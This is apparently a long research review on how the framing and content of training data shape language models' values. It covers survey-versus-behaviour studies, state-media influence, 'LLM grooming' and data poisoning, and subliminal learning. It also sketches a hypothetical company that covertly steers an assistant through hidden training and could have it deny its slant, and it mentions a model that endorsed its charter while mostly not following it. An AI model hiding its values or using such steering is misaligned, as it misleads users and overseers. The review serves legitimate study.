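Brazilek and Dunn found 15 significant effects, far more than chance would produce. Twelve remain significant after Holm's correction, even when it covers all 20 tests together. The weakest of the other three, moral vocabulary on Mistral, has a p-value of 0.049, which is very weak evidence for choosing a writing style.

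No statistical correction adjusts for the tests that researchers tried and dropped. Brazilek and Dunn disclosed the two measures they abandoned, so readers can at least take them into account.

### Survey answers and conduct

Most of these experiments measure what a model says or which written answer it prefers. *Survey-to-Behavior* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a change in stated values carries over to behaviour. Its training text varies content rather than framing, since it states outright how important each value is, but the question matters for every framing experiment that ends with a questionnaire.

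They wrote 594 short statements covering 20 human values, such as "I believe that open and honest communication is key to building trust". With a range of templates, these became 16,000 survey questions that ask a model to rate how much a statement motivates its actions, from 1 to 6. The experiment then went as follows:

1. They recorded the ratings that a model gave by itself.
2. They fine-tuned a copy to give low ratings for one value and its original ratings for the other 19.
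3. They fine-tuned a control copy on the original ratings for all 20.
4. They compared the two copies on new statements and on moral dilemmas.

The control is a good one. Both copies learned to answer surveys with a single digit, so only the lowered ratings separate them.

The method works well as a way to change survey answers. On new statements, the ratings for the chosen value fell by an average of 2.03 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 2.24 in Qwen3 8B and 1.87 in Falcon3 7B. Ratings for the other values moved by 0.21 points or less.

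The dilemmas came from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most at stake and two expected verdicts, one from someone who cares a lot about that value and one from someone who cares little. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses a friend a large loan. Someone who cares a lot about personal security should side with the writer, and someone who cares little about it with the friend. Nie and colleagues measured how much more probability the model gave to the verdict of someone who cares little about a value after training had lowered that value.

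The average shift was 11.4 percentage points in Qwen, 2.9 in Llama and 0.9 in Falcon. Falcon's verdicts hardly changed, although its survey answers had changed nearly as much as Llama's. Qwen's results also varied greatly between values, as this selection shows.

| Value lowered in Qwen3 8B | Fall in survey rating | Shift in verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to you | 3.20 | 5.2 points |
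| Tolerance | 2.81 | −4.7 points |
| Dependability | 1.54 | 16.4 points |
| Personal security | 1.32 | 34.4 points |
| Politeness and respect | 1.25 | −7.2 points |
| Justice and equality | 1.24 | 32.6 points |

The figures Nie and colleagues report don't strongly support their claim that the two measures generally agree. Across the eight values with more than 200 posts and a clearly labelled survey score, the correlation between the fall in rating and the shift in verdicts is about 0.45 for Llama, −0.28 for Qwen and −0.45 for Falcon (calculated from the published tables; the paper doesn't report these correlations). Eight values are too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero, but a bigger change in the survey clearly didn't guarantee a bigger change in judgement.

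Their explanation for the failures is more useful. The statements about politeness mention saying please and smiling at strangers, but the posts labelled politeness are about boundaries and difficult relatives. The statements about dependability mention keeping promises to friends, and the matching posts are about the same thing. Values seem to have carried over best where the test resembled the training text, though Falcon's verdicts on personal security were an exception and moved 6.4 points the wrong way.

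To measure how a model acts, rather than how it judges other people's disputes, Nie and colleagues used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games that counts how often a player seeks power, harms others or breaks moral rules. A player who chooses at random scores 100 on average. This time they changed several values at once, to match four profiles.

The profile meant to reduce power-seeking lowered Qwen's score for power from 128 to 102 and for harm to others from 194 to 102, where 100 is the random level. Its score in the games rose slightly. That's a large change in behaviour from a survey, but Qwen's moral violations stayed at 97, and the original model had been unusually harmful. The other two models started below 100 and had much less room to improve. Llama's violations rose under all four profiles, including the one designed to reduce them, and Falcon barely changed. Nie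 and colleagues played the games five times per model, which measures variation due to luck in the games but not variation between training runs.

Stated values and behaviour sometimes change together, but nobody could have predicted from the survey when they would. A shift in questionnaire answers in a framing experiment is therefore a reason to test behaviour.

### Values across Olmo's training

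A framing effect also has to survive the rest of a model's training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) tracks the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through training and tries to predict from the data how they will change. Olmo is an open model whose developers published its training data and a checkpoint from every stage.

The researchers gave each checkpoint 43,960 requests, each of which sets two values against each other without naming them, out of 265 in total. A language model graded how far the answer favoured each value. They then turned these contests into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rate chess players. Every value *i* gets a score *s*, chosen so that

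p(value i beats value j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

fits the results as well as possible. A value that scores one point higher than another should beat it about 73% of the time. How well one ranking describes a model varies a lot. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, which used the same method on commercial models, reports that the rankings predicted unseen contests correctly 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing gives 50%.

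Olmo's values changed most when it learned to follow instructions from examples, and then during direct preference optimisation. They changed least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because its tasks had checkable answers and its rewards weren't based on preferences. Values related to safety rose during instruction training but fell during preference optimisation, even though the developers had curated the preference data. After preference optimisation, for instance, the model had learned to validate a user's psychosis.

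Many of these changes reflected a single change in how often the model refused. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the answer that most favours the value is a refusal, so a model that refuses less will seem to hold dozens of values less strongly. The researchers built a second test without refusals and found that the same values still tended to move together, though less strongly. In an experiment on framing, wording that made a model slightly more cautious could easily be mistaken for wording that changed its whole character.

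To predict the changes, the researchers gave each value a direction in the model's activations, computed from example answers. For preference data, the prediction is

predicted change in a value = average of (activations on preferred answer − activations on rejected answer) · direction of the value

The dot product is large when the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones along the value's direction. Ranking the values by their dot products gives a prediction, before any training, of which will rise most. Sun, Conmy and Engels report in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter workshop version, that the predicted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the changes that preference training produced (1 would be a perfect match). They add that the method probably detects little more than the fall in refusals.

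The longer account calls its overall results "somewhat inconclusive". For one dataset of preferences about harmlessness, the method predicted a safer model because the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but the trained model became less safe. Even the preferred answers were worse than what the model would have written by itself, and the formula doesn't take that into account.

A prediction of this kind would be very useful for framing, because a developer could score two versions of a text without training on either. The method based on activations shows some promise. It partly predicted the decline in safety from a dataset of buggy code, which a method based only on the meaning of the text did not flag. The predictions were also about as good with 1% of the data. But nobody has reported a trial on matched pairs, and the tiny differences within such pairs are the reason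 data attribution failed for Brazilek and Dunn.

### A decisive test

A single experiment could avoid most of these problems. None of its parts is new, but no published study of framing appears to combine them all.

1. A writer or a language model produces several thousand documents in two versions that report the same events, such as the hospital's dismissals in the words of the press officer and of the union editor. People who have read only one version answer factual questions about it. The experimenters discard any pair for which the two groups' answers differ.
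2. One group of models trains on each version. A third group trains on the same number of tokens about an unrelated subject, in plain prose.
3. Each group contains several models with different seeds, and different writers produce separate sets of documents. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n models is 4 × √(2/n). That is 5.7 points with one model per group and 1.8 with ten, so a true difference of 5 points would be invisible in the first case and fairly clear in the second.
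4. The experimenters name the main test and the expected result before they train anything.
5. The graders don't know which model wrote an answer. This takes more than removing a label, because an answer full of axes gives its origin away. Somebody has to rewrite the answers in uniform language first, or the test has to score actions. The grader should come from a different model family, and people should check a sample.
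6. The tests measure behaviour at increasing distances: another report on dismissals, advice to a tenant about a rent increase, a decision on a factory's waste, and a long task in which the model acts for a company and nobody mentions values. Effects can reach further than one would guess. *How midtraining can help robustly align LLMs to animals* reports that models trained on documents about animal welfare also showed more compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned.
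7. All the models then go through the same ordinary post-training, and the experimenters repeat every test.

Further post-training could reverse the conclusion. In the work on animals, a gap between two models (47.9% and 51.7%) was still significant after 2,500 ordinary fine-tuning examples, but not after 5,000, when the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%. Commercial models go through far more post-training than that.

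## When value training becomes hidden steering

All text used to train a language model has some framing. Even a developer that adds none of its own passes on the framing of the text it collects, and different developers collect different text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a study of models from several regions, notes that a model's region of origin affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation of its answers. Because some framing is unavoidable, the dispute is over who may choose it and who has to know about it.

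Suppose a company applies the method of the cheese experiment to a shopping assistant, training it first on documents that explain a taste for cream cheese by pro-American values, and then on chats about cheese. The company could do this openly, by announcing that it wants the assistant to favour American goods and publishing the documents. Or it could do this covertly, by publishing only the chats and describing the product as an assistant with a few harmless tastes. If the method works, both assistants will take more pro-American positions on economic policy. They could have identical weights, so the difference between honest and hidden training can't lie in the model alone.

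Five questions might separate the two versions:

- Did the developer publish the values it meant to train?
- Do the training data match the published aim?
- Did the people who shaped the data have authority over the model?
- Could an outsider detect the steering?
- Does the model describe its own values accurately when somebody asks?

The covert company fails on the first two. Real cases are less tidy.

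### Published values, unpublished data

In 2021, OpenAI published an early example of openly declared value training, Solaiman and Dennison's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They wrote down positions on eight sensitive subjects, including health, injustice and political opinion, and gave a reason for each. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with those positions, and Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the answers.

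Human raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, found that the trained models followed the positions better than the original models did. The trained models also did better than models trained on ordinary passages from books and Wikipedia, so good prose alone doesn't explain the result. Only 6 of the 40 test questions resembled a training question.

Solaiman and Dennison wrote that "lack of a position is still a position", that their own came from an American point of view, and that no single entity should decide how models ought to behave everywhere. They also thought their method could support nearly any position.

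This is a good answer to the question about published values, but only a partial answer to the one about matching data. Seventy of the 80 training questions were on broad topics, and OpenAI's data policy kept nearly all of them private, along with their answers. One of the few disclosed questions is why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. That is a political question, and readers can't check how the writer framed the answer.

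Training also had effects beyond its stated aims. The original models associated "Jewish" with derogatory words and with genocide. The trained models associated it with intelligence instead, which Solaiman and Dennison call a new bias. A statement of values describes what the developer intended, so testing is needed to find out how training changed the model.

OpenAI's current model specification and Anthropic's constitution set out intended values in far more detail. But neither company publishes its full training data, so outsiders mostly have to trust that the data fit the documents. A mismatch can occur without deceit. OpenAI used a reward to encourage a playful style and ended up with a model that kept mentioning goblins. A reader of its specification would have had no warning of either the reward or the result.

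### Neutrality or documentation

Some governments have asked for neutrality instead. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order defines neutrality narrowly. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can show compliance by disclosing documents such as its system prompt or specification. The procurement guidance that followed in December 2025 also relies heavily on documentation.

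The open cheese company might therefore satisfy the order by telling users about its pro-American slant, and a developer that unintentionally inherits a slant from the web might too. The order also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to guard against, so its definition of neutrality reflects a political position.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* for documenting training data without forcing it into balance. They sampled six datasets used to train three families of open models and had language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents took a political side. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. In Olmo's fine-tuning conversations, the factor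 was 6.3.

They then compared the stances in the data with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The average correlation was 0.88. This sounds like strong evidence that a model gets its politics from its corpus, but the corpora are too alike to show it. Their stances correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.90 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least

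0.90 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.74

although it never trained on that corpus. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a correlation and doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

Their case against enforced balance doesn't depend on that figure. Giving every opinion equal room would mean including defences of Nazism, so somebody has to decide which opinions to include. They would rather have developers document what a corpus contains, so that others can trace and audit the model's behaviour.

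Documentation of this kind shows framing only in part. The left-leaning documents had more about minority rights and renewable energy, and the right-leaning ones had more about taxation and gun laws, so counting documents by political leaning doesn't separate the choice of subject from the choice of words.

The European Union's AI Act already requires the makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains and the use of synthetic data, among other things. Because it describes sources rather than wording, two developers could publish identical summaries even if one trained on the hospital reports with "trimmed" and the other on those with "swung the axe". The covert cheese company would have to disclose that it used synthetic documents, but not that they praise America.

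### Writing for future models

Who has authority over a model matters most when the training text comes from outside the company. Brazilek and Dunn advise animal advocates to use moral vocabulary and avoid hedging, because their writing may become training data. Advocates have no authority over anybody's model, but neither do novelists or journalists, and developers choose to collect what all of them publish.

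An earlier study concerned a real campaign by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that made 125 edits adding sourced material about animal welfare to articles on restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) claim that these edits shape how language models handle animal welfare. Gnauck belongs to the group.

Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of sections from the same Wikipedia articles, one about animal welfare and one about something else. They used data attribution to estimate which sections mattered most for a set of questions. The animal welfare sections made up 68% of the top five for questions about animal welfare and 52% for other questions about the same companies and people. Chance would give 50% in both cases.

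As expected, this shows that text about animal welfare helps a model predict other text on the subject. The study didn't compare the group's text with welfare text by other writers, so the effect can't be attributed to the group's framing. A fine-tuning test has the same weakness. Training Llama 3.2 1B on the edited sections lowered its perplexity on welfare text from 11.9 to 8.4. The abstract calls this text "held-out", but the methods section describes testing each model on the same two sets of text used for training. Either way, perplexity can improve without a change of stance, as Brazilek and Dunn later found. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure a chatbot's responses, so the subtitle's claim about "LLM values" goes beyond the evidence.

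The evidence about state media is much better. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large open training dataset for text that overlaps with news the Chinese state scripted or curated. They found such text in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.

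They also ran a training experiment. They continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
- a random sample of other Chinese web text

After standard English post-training, each model answered questions about China's leaders and institutions. All three training sets made the answers more favourable to the government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, the model trained on unscripted state news called the country a hybrid, and the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's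 democracy".

Because the news articles are matched by event, this is one of the closest things to an experiment on political framing in training. It doesn't fully isolate framing, because two articles on the same event can include different facts, and a government script presumably determines both the facts and the wording.

The evidence about commercial models is less direct. On the paper's companion website, Waight and colleagues report that human raters judged a model's Chinese answer more favourable to China than its English answer in 75.3% of comparisons. Chinese text could be more favourable for reasons unrelated to state control. The researchers say none of their six studies is decisive on its own, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional.

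The Chinese government has legal authority over Chinese developers, though not over American models, and it requires those developers to restrict politically sensitive content. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* treats such restrictions as censorship and distinguishes them from biases that a model inherits from its data. A Chinese developer that obeys the law is acting under legal authority, but its users still get censored answers, so authority over a model is not enough to make its training legitimate.

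Russia's "Pravda" network seems to be a more deliberate attempt. It publishes more than three million articles a year. Its websites are so awkward to use that the American Sunlight Project suspects, in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, that they are not mainly meant for people. The organisation calls the tactic "LLM grooming".

Studies disagree on whether it works. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes an April 2025 audit that tested four chatbots with 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited the network, almost always on obscure claims that reliable outlets hadn't covered. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers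 on contested topics.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because GDI deliberately looked for topics with little mainstream coverage. Neither is much evidence about training, because both concern chatbots that can search the web while they answer. A false article can therefore reach the user without having changed the model's weights. Testing for grooming would require turning search off and comparing models trained before and after the articles appeared.

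Seeding text doesn't require a state's resources. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text posted in public discussion sections of other people's web pages could plausibly reach pre-training data.

It is fairer to judge outsiders by whether they write for readers who can respond than by whether they have authority. The Wikipedia edits cite sources, and other editors can see and revert them. An article on a website that no person is meant to read doesn't get that scrutiny. But even open advocacy is harder to recognise once a model has learned from it. Waight and colleagues write that training separates information and opinion from their source, so a user can't tell that a phrase began as a government script.

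### Steering that nobody could read

A careful reader could at least inspect the text in all these cases, but inspection is often not enough. Even experts did little better than chance at guessing the effects of Ye and colleagues' datasets. Subliminal learning is an even harder case because the data contain no relevant words.

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the numbers. The student became fonder of the same animal.

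This matters here because it limits what anybody can learn about a model by reading its training data. It isn't an example of framing, since a list of numbers has no metaphors or stated reasons.

Their explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. A simplified version takes three steps. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the original model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *Jd*. One step of training that pulls the student towards those outputs, with a squared-error loss and a learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

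change in student = η Jᵀ J d

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · (change in student) = η |J d|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it some way towards that change. The formula doesn't require the inputs to mention animals. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

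*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that shared starting weights are necessary, but newer results contradict this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small open models that share some parts of their history but not others. They also trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median gain in the animal's probability among those students.

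| Student's relation to the teacher | Beat every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these rates are well above chance, so a preference can pass between unrelated models. But the effect is usually tiny unless the two models are closely related. One of the exceptions, a student that differed from its teacher in both respects, gained 61 points. The models have 160 million to about a billion weights, and the preferences are for animals, so the size of the effect on political or moral values in a commercial model is unknown.

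Part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the effect remained in one model family, but only 5 to 36% in another. An inspector with a comparison set could therefore notice that the frequencies were odd, but not that they encoded a preference for bears.

In a related experiment, the framing of a teacher's training text affected how much of a preference the student picked up. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic documents about people's love of bears, then had each teacher grade a student's predictions on ordinary text. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start barely changed the teacher's preference for bears, but the student picked up much less of it. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the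 teacher's preference but weakened the student's. Testing a teacher's values therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will pass on.

The covert cheese company could use this method to hide its work completely. It could train a pro-American teacher model, have it write harmless exercises, and publish them all. Nobody has shown that this trick works, but people reading the exercises couldn't rule out its use. A record of which model wrote the data, and how the developer had trained that model, would be more useful than the exercises themselves.

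Access to the weights helps too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying a hidden trait without the training data, using the changes in a student's weights and directions for words computed from the original model. This requires the weights of both models, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Outsiders can still test behaviour, but they have to guess which subjects to ask about. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's, so a test for the exact trait can miss the effect.

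### Asking the model and telling the user

The simplest test would be to ask the assistant whether it favours American goods. An admission would be a good reason to investigate, but a denial would be weak evidence that the assistant has no slant. In the trading-crew experiment, one model kept endorsing its charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following the charter. A developer could also train a model to deny a slant.

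Publishing the values avoids this problem, but disclosure doesn't excuse manipulation. For the philosopher Robert Noggle, manipulation means trying to lead another person's beliefs, desires or emotions astray, and an open guilt trip can do that. Suppose the cheese company describes its pro-American aim on page 60 of a public specification. A shopper who asks the assistant about import tariffs will probably never see that page and will mistake a slanted answer for impartial advice.

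A notice in the conversation would be better than disclosure in the specification alone, but it might not be enough either, because it also matters whether the assistant gives the user reasons. If it recommends an American cheese because the purchase supports American farmers, the shopper can accept or reject that reason. If it instead calls American cheeses "honest" and foreign ones "fussy", it steers the shopper without offering a reason to assess, whatever the specification discloses.
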